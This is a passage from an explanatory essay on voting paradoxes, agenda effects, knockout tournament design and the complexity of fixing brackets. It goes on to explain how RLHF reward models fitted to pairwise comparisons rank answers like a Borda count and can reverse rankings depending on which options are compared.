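Majority voting satisfies Arrow's IIA but can produce a cycle, and Borda scores always produce a ranking but violate Arrow's IIA. Arrow's theorem shows that this problem is general. Suppose a rule turns every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a transitive group ranking. If the rule satisfies Arrow's IIA and ranks X above Y whenever every voter does, it has a dictator, a single voter whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* calls the result startling because each assumption seems quite reasonable.

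The proof uses the three-voter cycle. A group of voters is *decisive* if, whenever its members agree on a pair, the rule adopts their preference regardless of how everyone else ranks that pair. The full set of voters is decisive because the rule respects unanimity. Any decisive group with at least two members can be divided into two parts. Suppose one part ranks the options A, B, C, the other ranks them C, A, B, and everyone outside the group ranks them B, C, A.

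The whole decisive group prefers A to B, so A ranks above B. Since the ranking is transitive, C must be below A or above B. If C is below A, the first part of the group prevails on that pair against everyone else, and if C is above B, the second part does. Under Arrow's IIA, a part that prevails on a pair here will prevail whenever the votes on that pair are the same. One can extend this to all other pairs by adding options that everyone ranks the same way relative to A, B or C. So one of the two parts is decisive by itself. Repeating the division eventually leaves a single decisive voter.

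Suppose a procedure for voting on two options at a time picks one winner for each pair, depends only on the votes on that pair, and respects unanimity. The theorem implies that, unless the procedure has a dictator, some set of rankings produces a cycle among three options. If sincere voters use the linear plan on those three, the chair can get any of them chosen by putting it last. Neither giving some members extra votes nor requiring two thirds of the votes to replace an older proposal with a newer one prevents this.

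A committee's choices can be path independent without a dictator if it accepts ties. For example, it could drop an option only if everyone prefers some other option on the list. In the three-voter cycle, however, this rule keeps all three options, so the committee still has to choose among them.

Restricting the possible rankings is another way out, since majority voting produces no cycle when preferences follow a single scale, as in the earlier example of low, medium and high funding. Ballots can also contain more than rankings. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, Dourado quotes Arrow's summary that satisfactory methods are "either imposed or dictatorial" if one excludes comparisons of utility between people. A committee that adds up scores out of 100 makes such comparisons. Its totals for A and B do not depend on C, as long as members do not adjust their scores when C is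 added.

A transitive group ranking protects against changes in the order of comparisons, but not against changes in the list of options. Vannucci calls the order the agenda's *structure* and the list its *content*. Arrow defended his IIA condition mainly as protection against people who manipulate the list. Vannucci argues that whether this protection requires IIA depends on when voters give their rankings.

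If the group first settles the list of options and members rank only those, protection against manipulation of the list is closely tied to Arrow's IIA. But when Vannucci adds some very weak requirements of even-handedness to IIA, the only rule left declares all the options tied, however people vote. If members rank every admissible option at the start, the group can compute one overall ranking and use the part that covers the listed options. Dropping an option then cannot reorder the others, even if the rule violates Arrow's IIA.

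This solution has drawbacks. Members have to rank options that may never come up, and the rules Vannucci studies sometimes produce a tie between two options even when everyone prefers the same one. Somebody also has to decide which options are admissible. In the earlier example with Borda scores, Right's party could no longer gain by entering Right-2 at the last minute, but it could still gain by getting Right-2 onto the original list.

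### Choosing between groups first

Hauser, in *Agendas and Consumer Choice* (1986), asked similar questions about shoppers whose choices are partly random. He distinguished two kinds of agenda. In a *top-down* agenda, the person chooses a group and then an option within it, as a tourist might pick a type of restaurant before picking a restaurant. In a *bottom-up* agenda, the person picks the best option in each group and then compares the winners. Hauser expected people to work top-down when they know little about the options and bottom-up when they know them well.

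The constant-ratio rule is immune to top-down agendas if the odds between groups follow their total weights. With weights of 2, 1 and 1, suppose the person first chooses between C and the group containing A and B. The group has three quarters of the total weight, and A has two thirds of the weight within the group, so the chance of choosing A is 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, as before. The group's weight always cancels out:

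(weight of A / weight of group) × (weight of group / total weight) = weight of A / total weight.

Hauser proved that no rule for random choice other than the constant-ratio rule is unaffected by every top-down agenda. But bottom-up agendas change the choice probabilities even under that rule.

| Plan | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose from all three at once | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Choose C or the group A and B, then choose within the group | 50% | 25% | 25% |
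| Compare A with B, then the winner with C | 44% | 17% | 39% |
| Compare B with C, then the winner with A | 67% | 17% | 17% |

B and C have equal weights, yet C is more than twice as likely to win if it enters last. Late entrants had the same advantage under the linear plan because of noise. It can also arise when a single person makes the choice. The lecture slides *Heuristic Choice Models* describe a model, published by the psychologist Frank Restle in 1961, in which a person picks one option from a pair and carries it forward into the next comparison.

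### When options resemble each other

The constant-ratio rule gives implausible results for similar options. In Hauser's example, a buyer is equally likely to choose a Honda Accord or a Buick Skyhawk. If the dealer adds a second Accord with a trivial difference, the rule makes all three cars equally likely, so the probability of choosing an Accord rises from 50% to 67%.

*Elimination by aspects* (Tversky, 1972) proposes a model that avoids this. Each option is a set of features, or *aspects*, and each aspect has a weight. The person picks an aspect at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and eliminates every option that lacks it. They repeat this until one option remains. Aspects that all the remaining options share don't affect the choice, because they eliminate nothing. If no two options share an aspect, the model reduces to the constant-ratio rule.

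Suppose being an Accord has a weight of 9, each version's own trim has a weight of 1, and being a Buick has a weight of 10. A buyer choosing between one Accord and the Buick is equally likely to pick either. With both Accords on the list, the total weight is 21, and the buyer picks the Buick with probability 10/21, or 48%. Each Accord has a 26% chance, because the buyer can either pick "Accord" first and then choose between the two versions, or pick that version's trim straight away. Adding the second Accord mainly takes buyers from the first, as one would expect.

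The general model is hard to use because it can have a different aspect for every subset of the options, which means up to 1,022 aspects for ten options. In 1979 Tversky and Shmuel Sattath proposed a simpler version called a *preference tree*, in which aspects form branches that do not overlap. A tree with ten options needs at most 18 aspects. Kohli and Jedidi (2017), in *Relation Between EBA and Nested Logit Models*, give the example of a traveller whose options divide into ground travel (by train, bus or car) and air travel (in one of three classes).

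Tversky and Sattath proved that elimination by aspects on such a tree gives the same probabilities as working down the tree and choosing a branch at each fork with probability proportional to its total weight. In the car example, the Accord branch has 9 + 1 + 1 = 11 of the total weight of 21, and each version gets half of that share, which is again 26%. Kohli and Jedidi showed that preference trees are also equivalent to the *nested logit*, a model in which analysts sort similar options into nests.

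An agenda that follows the tree therefore leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, but one that cuts across it can change them. Suppose a salesperson asks the buyer to choose first between two packages, one containing the Buick and the first Accord and the other containing only the second Accord. Hauser, following Tversky and Sattath, assumes that the chance of choosing a group equals the sum of its members' chances in a free choice. The first package then has a 74% chance of being chosen, which is split evenly between its two cars.

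| Plan | Buick | First Accord | Second Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-ratio rule, equal weights | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Elimination by aspects, no agenda | 48% | 26% | 26% |
| Buick or Accords, then within the group | 48% | 26% | 26% |
| Buick and first Accord together, or second Accord | 37% | 37% | 26% |

Hauser proved that, apart from coincidences in the weights, a top-down agenda leaves elimination by aspects unchanged only if it fits a preference tree or a full grid of features, such as televisions that are either colour or black-and-white and either consoles or portables. Asking buyers to choose first between consoles and portables, or first between colour and black-and-white, has no effect. But grouping the colour console with the black-and-white portable always helps the black-and-white portable if colour and consoles have the higher weights.

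The effect can be very large. Suppose the weights are 499 for colour, 1 for black-and-white, 251 for console and 249 for portable, as in one of Hauser's examples. In a free choice, the black-and-white portable has a 0.1% chance. If the buyer first chooses between the two mixed groups, its chance rises to about 12.5%. The colour console attracts half of all buyers to its group, and the black-and-white portable in that group then wins a quarter of the time because "portable" has nearly as much weight as "console".

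Bottom-up agendas, in which a buyer compares the televisions two at a time, have different effects. Starting with the feature on which the gap is widest makes the best television more likely to be chosen than in a free choice, while starting with the narrowest gap helps the weaker ones.

The 12.5% figure depends on buyers choosing afresh at the second step. Someone who picked a group for its colour console, and remembered why, would take the console. Hauser's results also concern one person's probabilities, and he cautions that a population of different people can behave differently as a whole even if each person follows the constant-ratio rule. His article contains no experiments, but Kahn, Moore and Glazer (1987) ran experiments with consumers in *Experiments in Constrained Choice*, discussed in the later section on experiments with people.

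### Is it irrational to depend on the agenda?

The classic argument against cyclic preferences is the *money pump*. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and owns C. A trader offers to swap C for B, then B for A, and then A for C, charging a small fee each time. The person accepts each offer and ends up with C again, having paid three fees.

Looking ahead can stop this if the trader leaves after the first refusal. A person who foresees all three offers knows that accepting A would lead them back to C, so they pay once for B and refuse A, much like a voter who looks ahead. But foresight fails against a trader who makes exactly three offers, each time offering whatever the person prefers to what they now hold, even if they refused it last time. Reasoning back from the last round, the person accepts every offer and again ends up with C, three fees poorer.

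A sensible rule can still produce cycles. An employer might treat test scores within five points of each other as equal and compare those applicants by experience instead. Suppose A scores 70 and has nine years of experience, B scores 74 and has six years, and C scores 78 and has three years. The employer prefers A to B and B to C on experience, but C to A on the test. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, studied rules of this kind and showed that people's cycles can be consistent and predictable, so not all of them are noise. Ignoring a small difference is reasonable in a single comparison, since the test is imprecise. It is harder to defend over a series of comparisons, where the differences add up to eight points and whoever sets the order of comparisons determines the winner.

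Choices can also depend on the list without forming a cycle, and money pumps are a weaker objection to such choices. *A Theory of Choice by Elimination* (Masatlioglu and Nakajima, 2007) describes a person who compares each option only with certain others and chooses the one that none of those others eliminates. This person can violate contraction consistency, yet the paper shows that money-pump arguments do not work against them. *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior* (Tyson, 2005) traces some violations to limited perception. In its model, the person has stable preferences but may fail to notice some of them when the list is long. Breaking the choice into short lists could then improve it.

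Sometimes the list matters because it affects what the person gets. In another of Hauser's examples, a traveller picks a tour company in January and a tour in June. One company offers a trip to Japan with or without free drinks on the plane. The other offers the Japan trip without drinks and a trip to Hong Kong. A traveller who is unsure where they will want to go may reasonably pick the second company and then choose Japan in June, giving up the drinks. Without the Hong Kong trip, they would have had no reason to pick the second company. With Hauser's weights, adding Hong Kong raises the chance of the Japan trip without drinks from 0% to 93%.

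A defender of contraction consistency can reply that this example describes the options incompletely. The traveller bought a trip to Japan together with the freedom to change their mind, which is a different option from the trip alone. The wine drinker might say that ordering the cheapest bottle on the list is a different act from ordering the same bottle when a cheaper one is available. The reply works in both cases, but if any change in the list can turn an option into a different one, no pattern of choices ever violates contraction consistency. The condition is useful only if we specify which differences count, and that requires a judgement about what people have reason to care about.

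The wine drinker's case is a problem for pairwise comparison either way. The second-cheapest of two bottles is the more expensive one, so their choices between pairs are transitive and contain no cycle that a search could find or a money pump could exploit. A knockout or a linear plan leaves them with the bottle at 40 whatever the order, but from the full list they would have ordered the one at 20.

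## Knockout brackets and noisy comparisons

The wine drinker always gives the same answer when comparing the same two bottles. Most judges are less consistent, and under the linear plan this noise gives an advantage to options that enter late, as the earlier examples showed.

The Bradley–Terry formula gives the size of this advantage. A, B and C again have strengths of 2, 1 and 1. If A enters last, it faces the winner of B against C. Either opponent has a strength of 1, so A wins with probability 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3. If A plays in the first match, it must beat both B and C, and its chance falls to 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.

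Now let A play B first, so that C enters last. With probability 2/3, C meets A, which it beats one time in three. With probability 1/3 it meets B, which it beats half the time. Its chance of winning is therefore

2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 7/18.

B and C are equally good, but B has to beat A and then C, so its chance of winning is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. C has to win only one match, and one time in three B has already knocked out A.

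### Seeding

In a *balanced* knockout, everyone needs the same number of wins, so nobody gains by entering late. The draw still matters because it affects who might eliminate a dangerous rival. Let A, B, C and D have strengths 4, 2, 1 and 1. If A meets B in the first round, it has to beat B and then the winner of C against D, which happens with probability 4/6 × 4/5 = 8/15. If the draw pairs A with D and B with C, A first has to beat D. In the final it meets B with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3, so its overall chance is

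4/5 × (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 4/5) = 128/225.

| Entrant (strength) | A meets B first | A and B kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| A (4) | 53.3% | 56.9% |
| B (2) | 22.2% | 26.7% |
| C (1) | 12.2% | 8.7% |
| D (1) | 12.2% | 7.8% |

Keeping A and B apart helps both, because each may never have to face the other. *Seeding* uses an earlier ranking to keep them apart. In the standard eight-entrant bracket, 1 plays 8 and 4 plays 5 in one half, while 2 plays 7 and 3 plays 6 in the other.

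With eight entrants, standard seeding can favour the second-best entrant over the best. In *Tournament design*, Devriesere, Csató and Goossens (2024) credit this result to Prince and others. For example, suppose entrants 1 to 5 all have strengths of about 2, with tiny differences that fix their order. Entrant 6 has a strength of 1, and entrants 7 and 8 almost never win. Entrant 1 has an easy first match, then meets entrant 4 or 5 and reaches the final half the time. Entrant 2 also has an easy first match, but one time in three, entrant 6 upsets entrant 3 and gives entrant 2 a weaker opponent in the next round. Entrant 2 therefore reaches the final 56% of the time and wins the tournament 28% of the time, against 26% for entrant 1.

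Horen and Riezman found that the best of eight entrants is most likely to win when it is paired with one of the two weakest and the second, third and fourth are in the other half, where they eliminate one another. Hennessy and Glickman's best bracket for 16 entrants similarly puts the seven weakest in the favourite's half. Other aims, such as making the two best entrants likely to meet in the final, call for different brackets.

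All of this depends on an accurate ranking. If an organiser wrongly ranks B last of the four entrants above, standard seeding pairs it with A, because the first seed plays the fourth. C's chance then rises from 8.7% to 12.2%, and A and B both become less likely to win. *The efficacy of tournament designs* (Sziklai, Biró and Csató, 2021) estimated the size of such errors from 900 performances at six chess tournaments. In its simulations with 32 entrants, seeding by the true ranking improved accuracy by up to 10%, but seeding by a ranking with realistic errors improved it by at most 3%.

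### Balanced and unbalanced trees

The linear plan is the most unbalanced tree possible, and it gives the organiser much more influence over noisy contests than a balanced bracket does. With strengths of 4, 2, 1 and 1 for A, B, C and D, the organiser of a balanced bracket can vary A's chance of winning only between 53% and 57%. Under the linear plan, A wins 43% of the time if it plays in the first match, and 74% if it enters last and B must win two matches to reach it. In the order A, B, C, D, the weak entrant D wins 30% of the time, twice as often as B.

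An organiser who knows the true order can use this imbalance to reward strength. Devriesere and colleagues report a theorem of Vu and Shoham that the linear plan can always favour stronger entrants over weaker ones if the stronger ones enter later. No balanced bracket with eight or more entrants can guarantee this for every set of win probabilities while also treating equally strong entrants equally. However, Chen and Hwang proved that a balanced knockout with a random draw gives stronger entrants better chances if the stronger of any two entrants also does better against every third one, as the Bradley–Terry model implies.

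### What extra comparisons achieve

In *double elimination*, an entrant is out after two losses. Everyone except the champion loses twice, and the champion loses at most once, so N entrants need 2N − 2 or 2N − 1 comparisons. For 32 entrants, that is 62 or 63, compared with 31 for a knockout, 80 for a five-round Swiss system and 496 for a round robin.

Extra comparisons do not always help find the best entrant. With strengths of 4, 2, 1 and 1, a randomly drawn knockout picks A, the strongest, 55.7% of the time. A round robin that breaks ties by lot uses twice as many comparisons and picks A exactly as often. If the knockout's matches are counted as part of the round robin, the knockout winner has at least two wins, and anyone with three would have won the knockout, so the winner always has the most wins or ties for the most. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the win totals contain all the information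 the results give about strength, so knowing who beat whom does not help to choose among those who tie.

Playing each knockout match as a best of three takes about seven comparisons on average and raises A's chance to 69%. This fits a 1960 result by Glenn, which Devriesere and colleagues include in their review. Among the formats Glenn compared for four entrants, the best entrant won most often in the best-of-three knockout and least often in the single knockout. But best-of-three matches are not long enough to make the draw less important. A wins 66% of the time if it meets B first and 70% if the draw keeps them apart, a gap as wide as before.

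In most simulations of larger fields, round robins outperform knockouts and double elimination outperforms single. Appleton found in 1995 that, in fields of 8 and 16, the best entrant won most often under seeded double elimination and a double round robin, and least often under the single knockout. Adding matches can also make the best entrant less likely to win. Lahvička estimated that in the Czech ice hockey league, the playoff that follows a double round robin cuts the strongest team's chance of becoming champion from 48% to 39%.

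Sziklai and colleagues made the most direct comparison of formats that use the same number of matches. They ran a million simulations for each of six sets of win probabilities, three of them based on real ratings in chess, football and tennis. They let eliminated entrants play on for the lower places, so their knockout took 80 matches, the same as a five-round Swiss system. The Swiss system ranked the whole field more accurately than the knockout in 56% of runs with the chess ratings, 71% with the tennis ratings and 94% in the scenario with the largest differences in skill.

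The two formats, however, chose the winner about equally well, as measured by the winner's average true rank. An ordinary knockout produces the same winner after 31 matches, which is less than 40% of the comparisons. The Swiss system is better at ranking the rest of the field, because one unlucky loss does less damage.

Repeating matches worked less well with 32 entrants than in small fields. Playing three matches at every stage tripled the number of matches but removed less than 8% of the ranking errors. Two parallel knockouts with different draws were more accurate and needed only twice as many matches as one. *ArenaRL* (2026), where a language model judges the matches, reports that double elimination with a random draw ranked entrants less accurately than a well-seeded knockout with about the same number of matches.

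Researchers disagree about the Swiss system partly because they tested it differently. According to *The efficacy-competitiveness frontier in the Swiss system* (2026), Appleton, who found it weak, tested it with 8 or 16 players over five rounds. Devriesere and colleagues caution that nearly every simulation uses its own model of win probabilities, which makes it hard to tell whether a result comes from the format or the model.

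### The tournament fixing problem

An organiser who knows only the odds of each match can shift entrants' chances by arranging the bracket, and can sometimes guarantee a winner if the result of every possible match is known. The *tournament fixing problem* is to decide, given who beats whom, whether some balanced bracket makes a chosen entrant win. The number of places in the bracket must be a power of two, and byes can fill any empty ones.

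In the earlier committee example with four options, everyone preferred C to D, yet the chair could make D win under the linear plan. A balanced bracket for four has only three possible draws. Pairing A with B and C with D makes C win, and the other two draws make B win. A and D can never win, because each beats only one option and a champion needs two wins. In a balanced bracket with N entrants, the champion must beat at least log₂ N of them. With eight entrants, it must beat one opponent that has won no matches, one that has won one, and one that has won two.

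The number of possible draws for N entrants is N!/2^(N−1), which is 315 for eight entrants, about 639 million for 16, and about 2 × 10^177 for the 128 players at Wimbledon. Vu, Altman and Shoham began the study of choosing a draw to favour a given entrant in *On the Complexity of Schedule Control Problems for Knockout Tournaments* (2009). In *Fixing a Tournament* (2010), Williams proved that deciding whether some draw makes a given entrant win is NP-complete if the rules forbid some matches. Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues proved that it is also NP-complete when all matches are allowed, and extended the result to double elimination, in *Fixing Balanced Knockout and Double Elimination Tournaments*.

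*NP-complete* means that checking a proposed bracket is quick, but a method that always found one quickly would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Aziz and colleagues prove this hardness by turning a logical formula into a list of entrants. Each variable has a group of entrants, which can produce the winner the favourite needs only if it leaves out two members of either its "true" set or its "false" set. Each clause also has a group, which needs a left-out member that fits the clause. The favourite can win exactly when some choice of true and false values satisfies the whole formula.

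### When fixing is easy

For many favourites, a winning bracket is much easier to find. Theorists call an entrant a *king* if, for every rival it loses to, it beats someone who beats that rival. Williams proved that if a king beats at least half the field, an organiser can always quickly find a bracket that it wins.

The method builds the bracket round by round. The organiser takes the entrants who would beat the favourite and pairs as many as possible with entrants who beat them but lose to the favourite. The favourite plays someone else it can beat. Any entrant who survives the round and would beat the favourite still loses to at least one winner from those pairs, since otherwise the organiser could have made another pair. So the favourite remains a king, and the organiser can repeat the method in the next round.

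A king with fewer wins can also win some bracket if everyone who beats the king loses to at least log₂ N of the entrants the king beats. Kim, Suksompong and Vassilevska Williams (2015) combined these and other conditions in one theorem in *Who Can Win a Single-Elimination Tournament?*. They also showed that whoever would win the most matches in a round robin can always win some bracket. But deciding whether a king who beats only a quarter of the field can win some bracket is NP-hard.

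Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Tournament*, found fast methods for cases in which few entrants beat the favourite or the favourite beats few others. The second case is simple because such a favourite can win only a small bracket. A favourite who beats only five others, for example, cannot win a bracket of 64, which requires six wins. The problem is also easy when no cycle includes the favourite, because the favourite can then win only if nobody beats it. But Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Degrees and Acyclic Neighborhoods*, showed that the problem can be NP-hard even when deleting a single match result would remove the favourite from every cycle.

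Random results usually make fixing easier. Kim and colleagues considered fields with a true order of strength in which the weaker entrant wins each match with a small probability p. If p is at least a constant times (ln N)/N, where N is the number of entrants, and the field is large enough, then for almost every table of results the organiser can make any entrant win by choosing the draw. The required minimum upset rate falls as the field grows, but the constant in their proof is 64, so the proof applies only if the rate is at least about 43% with 1,024 entrants or 1% with 65,536. It does not cover a field the size of Wimbledon's. The organiser must also know how every possible match would turn out before making the draw.

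Seeding limits an organiser's control over who wins a knockout tournament, but usually not by much. Suppose the favourite beats everyone except Z, and only Y beats Z. Without seeding, the organiser can have Y eliminate Z early. If Y and Z are the top two seeds, they cannot meet before the final, so Z must reach it and the favourite cannot win. Manurangsi and Suksompong (2022) use this example in *Fixing Knockout Tournaments With Seeds* to show that seeding can protect a tournament. But they also prove that when results are random, the organiser can still usually make any player win, at upset rates of the same order as without seeds.

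### Voting with incomplete preferences

Committee chairs often have to plan before they know how everyone will vote. *Dealing with Incomplete Agents' Preferences and an Uncertain Agenda* (Pini, Rossi and colleagues, 2009) studies voters who have revealed only part of their rankings and whose votes may carry different weights, as at a shareholder meeting.

Checking whether an option is certain to win under every agenda is easy, because it must already have a majority against each rival. We can also easily check whether an option could still come to win under every agenda, by filling in every missing comparison in its favour and seeing whether it then beats every rival. But deciding whether an option could win under at least one agenda, for at least one way of completing the rankings, is NP-complete. These results also hold for balanced trees.

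A chair who keeps only the pairwise totals may think that an option can win when it cannot, because the unknown parts of a ranking are not independent. Suppose a single voter has said only that they prefer A to B. If the missing pairwise results are treated separately, B could win by beating C after C has beaten A. But no ranking that puts A above B also puts B above C and C above A, so B cannot win.

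Pini and colleagues consider hardness useful in one respect, because a candidate who could easily discover that they had no chance might withdraw. The easy cases are also useful because a committee can stop collecting preferences once one option is certain to win.

### How much protection hardness gives

If P and NP differ, NP-completeness rules out a method that is fast for every table of results, but a particular tournament may still be easy to fix. A computer can try all 315 draws for eight entrants in an instant. The best general methods take time proportional to about 2^N, which is only 65,536 for 16 entrants. In larger fields, the organiser's favourite may meet one of the conditions above. The linear plan offers even less protection, because the chair can read a suitable order directly from the ring of wins described earlier.

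Uncertainty about the results is a more practical obstacle. Vu and colleagues proved that maximizing a favourite's chance of winning is NP-hard even if every match is either certain or a coin toss, and Aziz and colleagues showed that no fast method can guarantee a result close to the maximum unless P equals NP. But an organiser who only wants to improve the favourite's odds can try thousands of draws and keep the best one, because calculating the favourite's chance in a given bracket takes about N² steps. *On Controlling Knockout Tournaments Without Perfect Information* (2024) gives the first methods for uncertain results that are provably fast in certain restricted cases.

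How much an organiser gains from this search depends on how noisy the matches are. With strengths of 4, 2, 1 and 1, choosing the best draw instead of the worst adds less than four percentage points to A's chance. If the organiser knew the results in advance, choosing the draw could decide the tournament. A public random draw removes the organiser's choice, but each entrant's chance of winning still depends on the draw.

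## Reward models fitted to pairwise data

Developers fit a reward model to all the comparisons together, so their order does not affect which scores fit best. No answer is eliminated, unlike in a knockout, where a single upset can remove the best entrant. The agenda's influence comes from the list of answers and the plan for comparing them.

### Why the fit ranks by Borda score

The fit chooses the scores that minimize the total of the −ln P penalties described earlier. Raising X's score slightly lowers the penalty on every comparison X won and raises it on every comparison X lost. The slope works out to the number of wins the model predicts for X minus the number X actually had. At the minimum the slope is zero, so for every option X,

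sum over all Y of n(X,Y) × P(X beats Y) = number of comparisons X won,

where n(X,Y) is the number of times annotators compared X with Y. The model can be wrong about every individual pair, but it gets each option's total right.

If annotators compare every pair equally often, dividing an option's predicted and actual wins by its number of comparisons gives its predicted and actual average win rates. These are equal, and the actual rate is the option's Borda score. If option X has a higher fitted score than option Z, the model gives X a better chance than Z against every third option, and a better than even chance against Z itself. X therefore has the higher predicted average, and so the higher Borda score.

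Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell first showed that standard reward learning ranks options this way. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that the fitted scores are the only solution to this system of equations. Their version includes a small penalty on large scores, which developers need because an option that never lost would otherwise get an infinite score. The penalty adds a multiple of X's score to the left side of the equation. That side still increases with the score, so the ranking stays the same.

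Developers rarely choose the Borda count on purpose. An and Du (2026) remark in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that preference learning can amount to one even when its designers want to stay neutral about how to combine people's preferences.

### Red, green and blue

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Two rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. A colour gets one point each time a person prefers it to another colour, so red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Red therefore gets the highest reward, although three of the five people rank blue first. Without green, blue beats red by three to two and gets the higher reward.

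The fitted probabilities show where the error comes from.

| Pair | Share of people | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |

The model cannot fit both red's perfect record against green and its losing record against blue. It understates red's chances against green and compensates by overstating them against blue. Red still averages 70% in both columns, and blue 60%.

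Removing green changes the choice from red to blue, which violates contraction consistency, one of the three conditions called IIA. Blue is the Condorcet winner, so no cycle is involved. Adding annotators with the same mix of opinions would not prevent the violation.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the example on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. They generated 2,048 comparisons from the five rankings, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train the language model to name a favourite colour. With only red and blue on the list, the trained model almost never answered red. With green added, it answered red almost every time. This confirms that the theorem's prediction holds through the whole training process, but the test used one prompt, three one-word answers and artificial annotators, so it cannot show how often real preference data have this structure.

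### The same preferences under different comparison plans

If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, any comparison plan that links all the options, directly or through others, eventually recovers the true scores, though a poor plan takes longer. This is because the true scores predict each pair's long-run win rate no matter how often the pair is compared. If preferences do not follow the model, no set of scores can match every pair, and the fit gives more weight to the pairs that annotators compare most often.

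Consider a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. If annotators compare every pair equally often, each option wins half its comparisons, so all three get the same score. The table shows the scores, which add up to zero, when annotators compare one pair ten times as often as each of the others.

| Comparison plan | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally often | 0 | 0 | 0 | Three-way tie |
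| A with B ten times as often | +0.17 | −0.17 | 0 | A, C, B |
| B with C ten times as often | 0 | +0.17 | −0.17 | B, A, C |
| C with A ten times as often | −0.17 | 0 | +0.17 | C, B, A |

In the second row, the fit gives A a 59% chance of beating B, close to the true 60%. It places C halfway between them, even though C usually beats A and loses to B. These scores are fitted to the exact percentages, so more comparisons under the same plan would not change them.

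A reward gap of 0.17 gives A only a 54% chance of beating C, but the next stage of training can magnify this small preference. Developers train the language model to earn high rewards while staying close to its original behaviour, and they set a weight, β, on staying close. In the standard formulation, the ideal trained model has the original odds between two answers multiplied by e^(d/β), where d is the difference in reward. If β is 0.05, a difference of 0.17 makes A about 30 times as likely relative to C as it was before training. Even an exact tie does little to prevent a strong preference. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained their model on a three-way cycle of colours, it ended up giving the same colour every time (green in the run they report), presumably because of small random differences in reward.

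Leaving some pairs out can do more damage than comparing some pairs more often than others. In the earlier committee example, three voters ranked the options A, B, C, D; B, C, D, A; and C, D, A, B. The committee voted on B against C, then B against A, then A against D, and chose D, although everyone preferred C to D. Now suppose a large group of annotators holds these three rankings in equal numbers and compares only those three pairs. B beats C, A beats B, and D beats A, each two times out of three. The model can fit all three results perfectly by scoring each winner ln 2 (about 0.69) above the loser.

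| Option | Score from the committee's three pairs | Borda score from all six pairs |
|---|---|---|
| D | 2.08 | 33% |
| A | 1.39 | 44% |
| B | 0.69 | 56% |
| C | 0 | 67% |

The fitted model gives D an 89% chance of beating C, a comparison that D would lose every time. If all six pairs are compared equally often, the ranking reverses completely. Developers who had only the three pairs would see no warning, because the model fits all the data they have.

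### When a language model supplies the answers

A language model usually generates the answers that annotators compare, so they seldom see every pair from a fixed list, and the pairs they do see depend on what the model tends to produce. If the two answers in each pair are independent draws from the same model, the number of comparisons between X and Y is proportional to the probability of producing X times the probability of producing Y. The equation for the fit then implies that the reward ranks answers by their average win rate against an answer drawn from that model. This is a Borda score in which wins against common answers count for more.

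In the colour example, red then gets a higher reward than blue when green makes up more than 20% of the generated answers, and a lower one when green makes up less. A developer could therefore get opposite rankings of red and blue from the same five people by generating the answers with a different model. The ranking could also change during training. If training with the first reward model makes the language model avoid green, and the developers then collect new comparisons from the trained model, a reward model fitted to those comparisons will favour blue.

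*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that a related reversal can affect whole groups of answers. In its counterexample, a model produces four answers with probabilities of 10%, 50%, 30% and 10%, so the second is compared with the third 15 times as often as the first is with the last. By a measure based on the odds in each pair, people prefer the first two answers to the last two, yet the best Bradley–Terry fit gives the first two a lower average reward. The proof relies on preferences that no set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce, and it shows only that such a case exists.

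There is still a practical case for the standard method. Lambert describes the Bradley–Terry model as a useful approximation that often works well in training language models. The examples above do not contradict this, because they require preferences that depart from the model enough to change a ranking. In many comparisons between a good answer and a bad one, preferences will not depart that far.

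### Choosing from more than two answers

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) shows that giving annotators longer lists can make the problems of pairwise comparison worse if developers keep the same type of model. For longer lists, the Bradley–Terry model becomes Luce's constant-ratio rule, under which the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on the list.

Their example is a program that guesses someone's favourite pet, and it parallels the earlier example of a Buick and two Hondas. Half the people prefer dogs, and the other half prefer cats but split their choices evenly between "cat" and "feline". A model that follows the constant-ratio rule can match these shares only by making "dog" twice as strong as "cat", although the two animals are equally popular.

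When similar messages split the choices between them, a reward model can rank the minority's preference above the majority's. Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of message and 40% prefer another, and each query contains two messages of the popular kind and one of the other. Each popular message gets 30% of the choices and the less popular one gets 40%, so the less popular one gets the higher reward. With one message of each kind, the shares are 60% and 40%, and the popular one gets the higher reward.

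Xu and colleagues give a general condition for this failure when messages of the same kind are interchangeable. Among queries that contain both kinds, the popular kind gets the lower reward if it makes up a smaller share of the messages chosen than of the messages offered. In one of their simulations, 60% of people like the first kind of message and the original language model produces it 80% of the time. Because the model produces it so often, by their formula it makes up 66% of the messages on average in mixed queries with four messages, but it is chosen only 60% of the time, so it gets the lower reward. In mixed queries with two messages, it is always half of the messages, so a majority is enough. The simulated models learned to produce the popular kind when trained on pairs, but almost always produced the unpopular kind when trained on larger sets.

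They then tested a trained reward model, using the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly, while GPT-4 gave more information. They built two training sets of 800 queries each. Every query contained one GPT-3.5 response, along with one GPT-4 response in the first set and three in the second. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators. They told it to pick the response it liked best as someone who wanted a concise answer in 30% of cases, and as someone who wanted to learn more in the rest. It chose a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time in both sets.

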